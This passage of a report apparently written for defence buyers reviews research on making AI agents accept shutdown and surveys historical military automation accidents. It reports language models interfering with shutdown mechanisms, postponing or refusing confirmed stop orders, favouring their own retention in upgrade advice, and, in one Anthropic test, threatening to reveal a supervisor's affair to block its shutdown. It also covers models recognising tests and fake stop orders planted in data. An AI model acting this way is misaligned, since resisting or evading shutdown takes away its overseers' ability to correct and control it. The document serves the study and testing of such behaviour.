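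| | Score if the mission ends early | Score if it runs to the end | Chance of a full mission | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the receiver alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| Jam the receiver | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 |

An ordinary agent jams the receiver because that gives it a higher expected score. Thornley's agent compares the scores separately at each length and leaves the receiver alone, because that scores 10 rather than 9 at one length and 20 rather than 19 at the other.

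### What the experiments found

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first trained simple agents this way, in a single gridworld. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses evenly between two lengths. They also measured usefulness, the share of the available coins that the agent collected given the length of its run. Agents trained with either of two methods scored about 0.75 on both measures. Depending on the method, they were 11 or 18 percent more useful than agents with an ordinary reward, perhaps because the randomness kept them from memorizing the training gridworlds.

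The newest results are in a 2026 post by the same team, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on questions that offered a good and a bad option at each of two lengths. Afterward, both models chose almost evenly between the lengths and nearly always took the good option. A harder test used questions of a kind not included in the training, in which the models could sacrifice some of their score to make a longer run more likely, as the drone does when it jams its receiver. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen's average probability of making this sacrifice from 62 to 30 percent, and Llama's from 42 to 23 percent.

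This is encouraging because the training carried over to a different kind of choice. But in Thornley's theory the agent never pays, and these models still assigned a probability of about a quarter to paying. They were also answering multiple-choice questions, which are much easier to train for than long tasks with real tools.

The researchers also ran controls that show a limit of the design itself. When influencing the shutdown did not change the score, the trained Qwen model was close to indifferent. When influencing the shutdown improved the score at both lengths, the model favored doing so, as the theory predicts. If the drone saved a point of battery by switching off its receiver, it would score 11 or 21 instead of 10 or 20, so it would switch the receiver off. Thornley's agent will not give up points to avoid a stop, but it may still disable its receiver for some other reason.

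The design also does not guarantee control over other programs that the agent starts. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers concedes that the agent would create such programs if they helped it no matter when it was shut down. He expects that exact copies would inherit the agent's neutrality, and that the agent would not give anything up to hide them, so people would probably notice.

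### Making shutdown the goal

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2025) suggest giving an agent the goal of being shut down and making it do useful work to earn shutdown. An agent with this goal shuts itself down as soon as it can, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes about an earlier design, so the designers have to keep the switch out of its reach.

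In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer puts the agent inside two nested sandboxes (software environments that restrict what it can do), with the off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any ability that would worry the designers can escape it and switch itself off. For example, if they worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page that shuts the agent down on the first visit, and tell the agent about it. A weaker agent cannot reach the switch, so it works on its secondary goal instead.

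Conitzer shows that this design would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI under four assumptions: the designers anticipate every dangerous ability; AI improves gradually enough that they test a system able to escape the inner sandbox before they build a dangerous one; that system switches itself off at once; and the developers then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and doubts the last in particular, since developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. He also worries that people could come to depend on a system that finds its off switch years later.

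The proposal is poorly suited to weapons. An armed drone with the goal of being switched off could fire on its own side to make its operators switch it off. An enemy might also be able to disable the drone without shooting it down, by showing it an easier way to switch itself off. The design is better suited to a laboratory, where if a new model shut itself down, its developers would learn that it is more capable than they thought.

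### Ranking obedience first

Nayebi responds to his own negative result about single reward functions by scoring the agent on five separate objectives, in this order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's decision.
2. Keep the off switch reachable.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid changes that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

The weights make the higher objectives dominate. Suppose they are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and +10. An agent that acts without waiting drops from +1 to −1 on the first objective and loses 200 points. It can gain nothing on the second objective, because waiting already leaves the switch reachable, and at most 120 + 50 + 20 = 190 points on truthfulness, caution and the task together. So the agent waits, however confident it is. The confident robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, stopped deferring to an operator who was wrong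 one time in ten.

The five scores still add up to a single number, but the design differs from an ordinary reward because it rewards waiting directly. In the one-step game that Nayebi analyzes first, the agent can only act, wait or switch itself off, so it cannot tamper with its own rewards. He extends the guarantee to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents, and shows that small errors in learning the five objectives cause only a limited risk of failure. The main remaining problem, in his view, is teaching an agent what counts as a true statement or an irreversible change.

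The design has a gap when an aircraft loses its link. The agent waits whenever it can, but an aircraft without a link has nobody to wait for. The first objective then penalizes acting and switching off equally, so the lower objectives determine which it does. An armed force would have to specify separately what the aircraft should do in that case.

Nayebi also proves that an agent can accept correction perfectly and still do more harm than good. An obedient drone with an inattentive operator is an example. His guarantee that people benefit overall holds only if the operator stops the agent whenever the evidence favors stopping, and if switching off is not harmful on average. The second condition may be false for an aircraft in flight.

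### The safety tax

Thorstad argues that some of these designs have a high safety tax: they give up too much performance for safety. He makes the case in detail against Thornley's design. In the gridworld, an agent that always chooses the long run collects 4 each time, while one that chooses at random averages 3. If the distant coin were worth 100, the random agent would average 51 and the other would collect 100. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, because the agent keeps choosing at random however valuable the long run becomes. In this example, the loss approaches half of what the agent could have collected.

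He compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. The dodger ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley's agent similarly does its best for each possible time of shutdown but ignores how its choices affect when shutdown happens.

The 2026 post does not mention Thorstad but partly answers him. It reports that the extra cost of training is small, but Thorstad is concerned about lost usefulness. The post's measure of usefulness leaves out the loss he has in mind, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. The researchers acknowledge that this is not what people usually mean by useful. They cite Thornley's argument that such agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, and they plan to test it.

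Thornley's case that such agents can be useful is reasonable for many jobs. The agent chooses at random only when it can decide for certain how long it will run. If every option carries some risk of early shutdown, the agent compares the options' scores at each possible run length, as the drone did, and does the task well. Software that orders spare parts would probably lose little usefulness, since few of its decisions affect when someone shuts it down.

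A weapon under attack is different because enemy fire can also end its run. Suppose the drone can dodge a missile by burning fuel worth one point, which raises its chance of completing the mission from 50 to 90 percent, the same numbers as in the table. If the drone treats being shot down like being switched off, the reasoning that keeps it from jamming its receiver also keeps it from dodging.

Designers could try counting only an operator's stop as the end of a run, and counting destruction by the enemy as a low score within a run. The drone would then have a reason to dodge attacks. But it would need to distinguish an operator's stop from enemy action in combat, and an enemy could try to make that harder, for example by imitating a stop command. The gridworlds contain coins, walls and buttons but no opponent, so they provide no evidence on whether an agent could learn to make this distinction.

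Nayebi's design causes delay instead. A gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles may have only seconds to fire, and under his ranking it would spend them waiting for an answer. An enemy could lengthen the delay by jamming the link. For such weapons, the Pentagon's directive requires that an operator be able to step in, but not that the weapon wait for permission.

Thorstad thinks developers should establish how common shutdown resistance is, and what causes it, before they accept such a drawback. That is good advice for armed forces too. A homing missile cannot plan around its limits, so a buyer worried about one doesn't need an agent with unusual preferences. For a capable agent on a weapon, limits outside the agent's control are probably a better first step, since they don't require the agent to be neutral about its own survival.

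### What a buyer could specify

None of the five designs is ready to be a contract requirement, but several suggest behavior that a defense ministry could ask for and test now.

| Requirement | Acceptance test |
|---|---|
| The system stops partway through a task | Insert stop orders at many points in recorded missions and count the failures |
| Interruptions do not teach the system to avoid them | Train one copy with interruptions and one without, then compare their behavior |
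| The system does not give up performance to keep running | Offer it choices in which a small loss makes a stop less likely, and others in which interference costs nothing |
| The system reports a broken stop channel | Break the channel during a trial without warning |
| Any program the system starts also stops | Stop the system and look for anything still running |
| Stopping leaves the system in a defined safe state | Order stops at the worst moments, such as over a town or just after a weapon release |

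Biyani and colleagues have already built a version of the first test for language models. They insert a stop request into a recording of an agent at work and observe what the agent does next. They used six differently worded requests at ten points in each of 50 tasks, or 3,000 trials per model in each setting. If a system never failed in 3,000 independent trials, a buyer could be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate was below 0.1 percent. These trials justify less confidence because they reuse the same 50 tasks and so are not independent.

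The contract would also have to specify who has the authority to order a stop and on what grounds, which no test can determine. Perez objects that stop-button rules rarely settle these questions. A ministry can write down answers to both before it buys anything.

Nobody yet knows how to test whether a system that accepts shutdown in trials will also accept it on a real mission. An agent that could recognize a trial might obey shutdown commands only during trials, and more trials of the same kind would not expose it. Researchers have trained neutrality into small models, but nobody yet knows whether it would last in much more capable ones.

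Enemy tampering is harder still. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever violate the conditions for corrigibility, but he shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. So in principle, engineers might be able to certify a drone for a single flight but not for its whole service life.

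## Experiments: how language models respond to shutdown

Researchers test whether language models resist shutdown by giving a model a task, announcing a shutdown partway through, and counting how often the model allows it. In some tests every model complied, but in others models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials. The results depend on the model, the wording of the instructions, and whether the model can check who sent the order.

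### Arithmetic with a shutdown warning

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models, run for Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems. Each model had to solve a series of simple math problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next such command would shut the machine down. A model that ran the command anyway accepted the shutdown and left its task unfinished. A model could answer further problems only by interfering with the shutdown mechanism, which the researchers counted as resistance.

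The three most capable models by Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, interfered in 88 to 95 percent of trials when their instructions did not mention shutdown. These rates are less alarming than they sound, because the models had been asked only to finish the problems. When the user's message also told them to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when the instruction explicitly covered shutdowns that interrupted the task. It was 2 percent under the strictest wording, which put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction".

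Schlatter and colleagues were also surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions before the user's first message. The 97 percent figure presumably comes from such a trial, since the model was explicitly told not to interfere and the rate is well above Grok 4's 72 percent. An armed force would probably put its standing rule about stopping in the system prompt, so someone should repeat this comparison on newer models.

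### Google DeepMind's explanation

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that the models could not tell which of two conflicting instructions took priority, a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The team built its own version of the arithmetic test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each set of instructions. It also used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if its very next action was to run the command that triggered the shutdown. Even a brief look around first counted as a failure.

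| What the instructions said | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Finish the problems | 7% |
| Finish the problems, but comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown explicitly ahead of everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three sets of instructions, in 500 runs each. The threat of replacement, which the team had added to provoke any survival instinct the models might have, made no difference. But 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and the team accepts that resistance could return if the test were modified.

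Some of the original failures were misunderstandings. The team noticed that Gemini sometimes took no action after the warning because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. The clearer instructions therefore also explained what to do.

Google was testing its own model, but an outsider has confirmed part of the result. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, used Palisade's published code to test o4-mini. When the system prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the model interfered in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4 percent Palisade reported. When the instruction used wording modeled on Google DeepMind's, the model interfered in none.

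Palisade had also tried clearer wording, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind's researchers tested Palisade's wording in their own setup, and it again worked less well than theirs. They concluded that the test is too sensitive to wording to show whether a model values its own survival. They saw it as evidence more of a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions than of models pursuing their own agenda.

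A commenter under the post objected that the model had still worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and that the clear instruction had only outweighed this reasoning. The commenter expected the reasoning to become stronger as companies train models on longer tasks, and doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful step it might lead to. Another participant replied that the model's pursuit of its current task explains all the results, so there is no need to assume a general tendency toward self-preservation.

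Both explanations predict that a model with an important task and a vague rule about stopping may keep going. If ambiguity is the whole problem, an armed force can solve it with well-tested instructions, but if the commenter is right, those instructions may become less effective in later models.

### Thorstad's reasons not to generalize

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will unless developers intervene. He argues that this is not good evidence that they would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. The arithmetic test involved no significant harm, and it was one study of one task. Most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. Google DeepMind had also shown that clearer instructions removed the behavior in three models.

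Thorstad's point about Grok 4 holds for instructions in the user's message but is weaker for instructions in the system prompt, where o4-mini also interfered in a substantial share of runs. He treats the threat to wipe and replace the model as a reason for the shutdown, and suggests that models comply when they know the reason. But the models already complied every time without the threat, so the result is not evidence that giving a reason helps.

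Palisade Research later tried a second task, described in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, in which a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room. The room contained a big red button that shut the robot down at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made interference less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

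Ten trials are too few to establish a rate, since a result of 3 in 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The demonstration is more useful for showing two flaws in the button's design. The button worked through software that the model could affect, and the delay until the next action gave the model a chance to interfere. A button that cut the power directly would have avoided both problems.

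### ShutdownMod's 63,000 stop requests

Companies have since released successors to all the models named so far. Biyani and colleagues tested seven recent models with ShutdownMod, their method of inserting a stop request into a recording of an agent at work. They used three sets of recordings: agents fixing bugs in real software projects (SWE-bench Verified), agents doing difficult jobs on the command line (Terminal-Bench 2), and real developers' sessions with a coding agent (SWE-chat). The researchers planned 63,000 evaluations in all.

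The model can respond to a shutdown request by stopping, postponing the shutdown, refusing, or first asking for the sender's signature to be checked. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance.

| Model (developer) | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
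| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These rates are far lower than those in the arithmetic test. Grok 4.6 almost always complied, although Grok 4 had been the most resistant of the three models Thorstad singles out. xAI may have trained the resistance out, but the tests are too different to show this. In the arithmetic test a model could interfere with the shutdown mechanism, whereas in ShutdownMod it can only reply to a request.

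Some replies neither stopped nor continued the task, such as those that were empty or in the wrong format. Biyani and colleagues list these separately, but a commander waiting for a system to stop would count them as failures too. With these included, requests to stop failed 3.2 percent of the time on SWE-bench, 9.7 percent on Terminal-Bench and 3.3 percent on SWE-chat. DeepSeek's failure rate on Terminal-Bench was 28.5 percent.

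Qwen's results may matter most to armed forces. A vehicle that has to work without a data link needs a model that can run on board, and Qwen is fairly small and anyone can download it. But size does not fully explain why models fail to stop. In a smaller test, 19 models received an unsigned order to stop. Qwen 3.5 9B failed to stop in 78 percent of 50 tasks and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 44 percent, while Anthropic's Opus 5 always stopped.

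ShutdownMod answers part of Thorstad's complaint about relying on one task and one model, but Google DeepMind's objection still applies to some of the results. The instructions listed postponing and refusing as available answers and did not say that a stop request took priority over the task. On SWE-chat, 70.5 percent of non-compliant replies chose one of those two answers. Nearly a fifth of the non-compliant replies on that set accepted the stop request and then selected "postpone", which looks more like a mistake than resistance. On the other two sets, most non-compliant replies issued more commands for the task, which is harder to attribute to the answers offered.

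### Wording and timing

The six requests included different reasons for stopping. Non-compliance was lowest in all three sets when the stated reason was that the task had been cancelled, at between 0.3 and 1.1 percent. In this request, the model was also told that nobody would use its changes, which left little reason to finish them. The result fits Google DeepMind's finding that models comply when no unfinished task competes with the order.

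Another request said the model had used 95 percent of its token budget (its allowance of text) and told it to stop immediately. This request caused the most non-compliance on SWE-bench. Kimi treated one such order to stop as a deadline, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

The differences were much larger when the researchers removed the signature check. On Terminal-Bench, the models then failed to stop after 31.1 percent of budget warnings and 23.7 percent of bare orders to stop, but after only 3.1 percent of emergency halts from a "human overseer". Fable 5 failed to stop after 70 percent of the budget warnings and 4 percent of the emergency halts. An armed force could therefore reduce failures with little effort by testing several wordings on each system and using the most effective one, though an enemy might learn that wording too.

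The timing of the request also affected compliance, in opposite directions for different models. DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 percent for requests near the start of a recording to 6.1 percent near the end. Across the models, replies saying that the work was almost finished also became more common late in the SWE-bench recordings. Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 percent to 2.9 percent, largely because the model described fewer of the later requests as suspicious. A tester who sent every stop order at the same point in a mission would miss patterns like these.

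### Checking who sent the order

A language model receives its instructions as text, and much of the data it works on is also text, so a stop order in a document might come from the operator or from whoever wrote the document. The operator can settle the question by adding a digital signature made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the order came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it.

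In ShutdownMod, the model receives in advance a short code that identifies the operator's key. If the model requests a check, a separate program called the controller verifies the signature and reports the result. The model then decides what to do. The signature also covers the task and the time of the order, so an attacker could not reuse an old order to stop a different task.

The models chose whether to check. On Terminal-Bench, Grok and Fable obtained a confirmation in more than 80 percent of cases, while GPT-5.6-Sol did so in about 7 percent and usually stopped without one. Qwen failed to comply in 1.8 percent of cases with a confirmation and 28.7 percent of cases without one. This does not prove that checking made Qwen comply, since it may have checked mainly when it was already likely to stop.

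Models did not always stop even after a shutdown order had been confirmed. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had completed its fix but not yet submitted it. On SWE-chat, 60.8 percent of non-compliant replies came after the controller had confirmed the order. These replies amount to only about 1 percent of confirmed orders, because the models asked for confirmation so often there.

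Biyani and colleagues also ran the six requests as plain text, without a signature or any other way to check the sender. They report that non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7 to 47.5 percent for Qwen and from 0 to 23.0 percent for Fable. This comparison exaggerates the rise, because every reply other than a stop counted as non-compliance in the runs without signatures. The first two columns below instead show the share of genuine requests that did not produce a stop.

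| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Failed to stop, check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a planted fake, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

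Six of the seven models still did worse without the check, but DeepSeek did much better, mainly because it often gave no clear decision when the check was available. The increases were smaller on SWE-bench, and Grok stopped every time in both versions.

For the last column, the researchers hid fake versions of the overseer's emergency halt in data files, computer code and database results that the model read during its task, so stopping was a mistake. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, and Qwen stopped for none.

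On Terminal-Bench, the researchers added even the genuine requests to the command line's output, where an attacker might also be able to plant one. A cautious model therefore has good reason to distrust an unsigned request. But most of the models that ignored genuine requests did not raise this concern. Across both sets of recordings, in 77 percent of the failures the model neither stopped nor gave a decision about the request.

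### The commander's order and the enemy's

A military system has to obey its commander's orders to stop and ignore the enemy's. Suppose an intelligence program reads captured documents, so much of its input is text the enemy wrote. If it behaved like Gemini in the runs without signatures, it would fail to obey about 1 in 25 of its commander's orders to stop, but the enemy could stop it about four times out of five by planting an order in a document. If it behaved like Qwen, the enemy could rarely stop it, but it would fail to obey nearly half of its commander's orders to stop.

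ShutdownMod does not show that signatures resolve this dilemma, although they ought to. In the main runs on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, every completed check confirmed that the order was genuine, so no model there had to reject a forgery. The tests with fake orders offered no signature check. A ministry considering such a system would need tests in which some orders carry valid signatures and others carry forged ones or none. A signature gives little protection to a model that usually stops without checking, as GPT-5.6-Sol does.

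The controller already verifies signatures, and it would be safer if ordinary software also cut the model off as soon as a valid order arrived, instead of leaving the decision to the model. This design follows Perez's distinction between a model and the program that carries out its output. The enemy could not trigger the cut-off by planting text, and the commander would not depend on the model's cooperation.

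In the arithmetic test, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism they could reach, so the controller in this arrangement would have to run where the model cannot alter it. Even then, a signature does not help if the enemy steals the key or jams the link that carries the order.

### Replacement and pressure

Corrigibility also covers replacement and modification. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested whether a model's advice about an upgrade depends on the role it is given. The model first plays a system already in use and says whether a company should replace it with a rival that scores slightly better on average. It then plays the rival and answers the same question with the same scores. If it recommends keeping the old system in the first role but replacing it in the second, the researchers count this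 as self-preservation bias.

They ran 1,000 such scenarios on 23 models. The bias appeared in 3.5 percent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7 percent for a fast version of Grok 4, and it exceeded 40 percent for 13 of the models. It was most common when the rival was less than two percentage points better. When the gap was that small, models in the first role often invented drawbacks of switching that they dismissed in the second role. The bias also persisted in six models when the old system was a known security risk.

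The design avoids asking models whether they want to survive, which training may have taught them to deny. But a model that plays the old system may argue for its side as a lawyer would, without any interest in its own survival. A low score is ambiguous too, because in a version with real product names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any competitor, including some with worse published results. An armed force should therefore not rely on a system's advice about its own replacement.

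Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, test models under sustained pressure. Their 904 scenarios cover 37 kinds of behavior, including responses to shutdown, and follow-up messages may push harder if a model begins to give way. Among 24 models, those that did well on one kind of behavior tended to do well on others, but self-preservation was an exception. A good general safety score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model responds to shutdown, and a buyer would have to test for that separately.

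### Recognizing a test

Google DeepMind researchers searched Gemini's written reasoning in the runs where it did not comply at once. In 33 percent of those runs, the reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When the instructions warned of a shutdown, there were fewer failures, but the share with such speculation rose to 89 percent. Gemini may have treated the shutdown as a puzzle to solve, which would make it look more resistant than it is. Tests could also make a model look safer than it is, if it obeyed only in tests.

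Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each recording was to come from a test. With the stop request included, recordings averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Real user sessions from a separate collection scored 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural to the two judges as real use. The models under test may have seen the recordings differently.

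SWE-chat's rate of non-compliance fell between those of the other two sets, though it should have been the highest if models complied more often when a test was obvious. This is only weakly reassuring because the three sets also differ in their tasks, interfaces and scoring rules. When Migliarini and colleagues told one Qwen model directly that it was in an evaluation, the bias of the version that reasoned before answering fell from 33 to 20 percent, although its results varied a lot between runs. The bias of a version that answered directly hardly changed.

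### From coding tasks to military missions

Apart from the robot dog's patrol, the shutdown tests consist of math problems and software work. None involves a weapon, a radio link or an operator under fire. Interrupting a bug fix does little harm, whereas a military system might be defending people when it is ordered to stop. Nobody has shown whether higher stakes would make a model more or less likely to comply.

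ShutdownMod also measures only the reply to a request. The researchers blocked any further commands, and a reply that accepts the shutdown does not prove that every process would have ended. The method also does not detect an agent that prevents the request from being sent. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. If such a threat worked, no request would be sent and ShutdownMod would not record a refusal.

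The explanations in models' replies are also uncertain evidence of why the models act as they do. Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to classify the explanations in non-compliant replies. On SWE-bench, 52.1 percent of these replies contained no explanation. The most common explanation on SWE-chat was that the task came first (25.8 percent), and on Terminal-Bench that the request seemed suspicious (38.6 percent).

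Most of those suspicious replies came from Qwen, and few of them included the signature check that would have shown whether the sender was genuine. The omission may have been a mistake, or the suspicion may have had little to do with why Qwen kept working. Testers could learn more by requiring the check, because doubt about the sender would no longer explain why a model continued after confirmation.

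## The record of military systems that had to be stopped

Armed forces lost control of automated systems long before language models could read a stop order. By 2014, The Washington Post's *War zones* had found more than 400 major crashes of large US military drones since 2001. Causes included mechanical breakdown, human error and bad weather. There is nothing left to stop when a drone crashes immediately, but in a smaller group of accidents, the system kept working and people had to intervene. Paragraph J addresses that situation.

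### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defense system. Its computer classifies the objects its radar detects, and the system can launch missiles at them with or without an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the descending plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The Patriot's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

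Identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that sends an aircraft a coded challenge and checks for a coded reply, should have saved the plane. But the Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The Patriot crew could also have saved the plane by waiting, since the inquiry board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew fired instead, having learned, like other Patriot crews, to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

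According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, the Army then kept its Patriots in standby to prevent them from firing automatically. On 2 April, one battery's computer reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system from standby to ready to prepare for an engagement. The battery was in automatic firing mode, which the operator either did not know about or had forgotten, so it launched at once. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

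Standby mode disengaged the Patriot by leaving the system on but unable to fire. This worked until an operator took it off standby by mistake. Commanders then barred crews from using the fully automatic modes, according to *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* in the military newsletter Trench Art.

Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the 2003 Iraq war hit friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley 2007), written for the Army Research Laboratory, examines why such shootdowns had become almost inevitable. Earlier tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training didn't cover this and consisted largely of rote drills. Hawley attributes the shootdowns to automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on automated systems, and traces that bias to decisions that designers, trainers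 and commanders had made years earlier.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, friendly flights outnumbered the enemy missiles that Patriots engaged by more than 4,000 to 1. The board recommended more operator control.

But the crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final say. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had no wider picture of the airspace and little to check the computer against. An operator's veto adds little protection if the operator learns about the target only from the computer that made the mistake.

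### A Reaper over Afghanistan and a Fire Scout near Washington

On 13 September 2009, controllers in the United States lost contact with an armed MQ-9 Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan. Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* describes this as a loss of "positive control", the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. The drone was flying toward Tajikistan, and repeated attempts to regain control failed.

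The Air Force sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram, and its crew fired a missile that destroyed the Reaper's engine. The drone's controller regained the link at the last minute and steered the drone into a remote mountainside. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) gives these details, citing a New York Times report based on documents published by WikiLeaks. The U.S. Air Force's official statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, confirms that a crewed aircraft acted to bring the drone down and that nobody reported civilian injuries or damage. It is unclear how long the Reaper flew out of control.

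The stop worked, but it required an armed fighter close enough to reach the drone before it crossed the border, in airspace where no enemy was likely to interfere. An air force could not do this for dozens of drones at once.

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter with a maximum weight of more than 3,000 pounds, at Patuxent River in Maryland. Ground operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff, FlightGlobal reported. A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said that when contact is lost, a program should bring the aircraft straight back to land, but "that did not happen as planned". The Fire Scout flew 23 miles toward Washington and entered restricted airspace, but the incident ended without a missile being fired.

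The operators moved to another ground control station, restored the link and ordered the helicopter to land at a nearby field, according to The Register's *'Software error' sends droid off military reservation* (2010). An admiral blamed a "software logic flaw". Regaining control took about 30 minutes according to the New York Times, cited in IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course*, or about 20 according to CNN, cited in Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010). The automatic return, meant for a complete loss of contact, had failed, but the second station worked because whatever had broken the first connection did not affect it.

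### Drone boats off California

In July 2025, the US Navy held a test off California to show off the Pentagon's leading autonomous boats. One boat, built by Saronic, stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat, built by BlackSea Technologies, ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and fell back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat drifting in the footage as the other approaches at high speed.

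A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea craft suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Rescuers recovered him and he declined medical treatment, according to DroneXL's *US Navy Drone Boat Program Faces Crashes* (2025). TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), also drawing on Reuters, attributes the setbacks to software problems, communication failures and human error.

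It is unclear whether anyone sent either BlackSea boat a stop command. In the collision, the impact came moments after the stall, while the officials' attention was on the boat that had already stopped. That boat became an obstacle only because the one behind it kept going, so a safe way to deactivate one vessel in a group has to include signaling the others. The towing accident would have been simpler to prevent. If the crew had physically disconnected the engine before the tow, no software error or stray command could have started it.

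### Did any of these systems resist?

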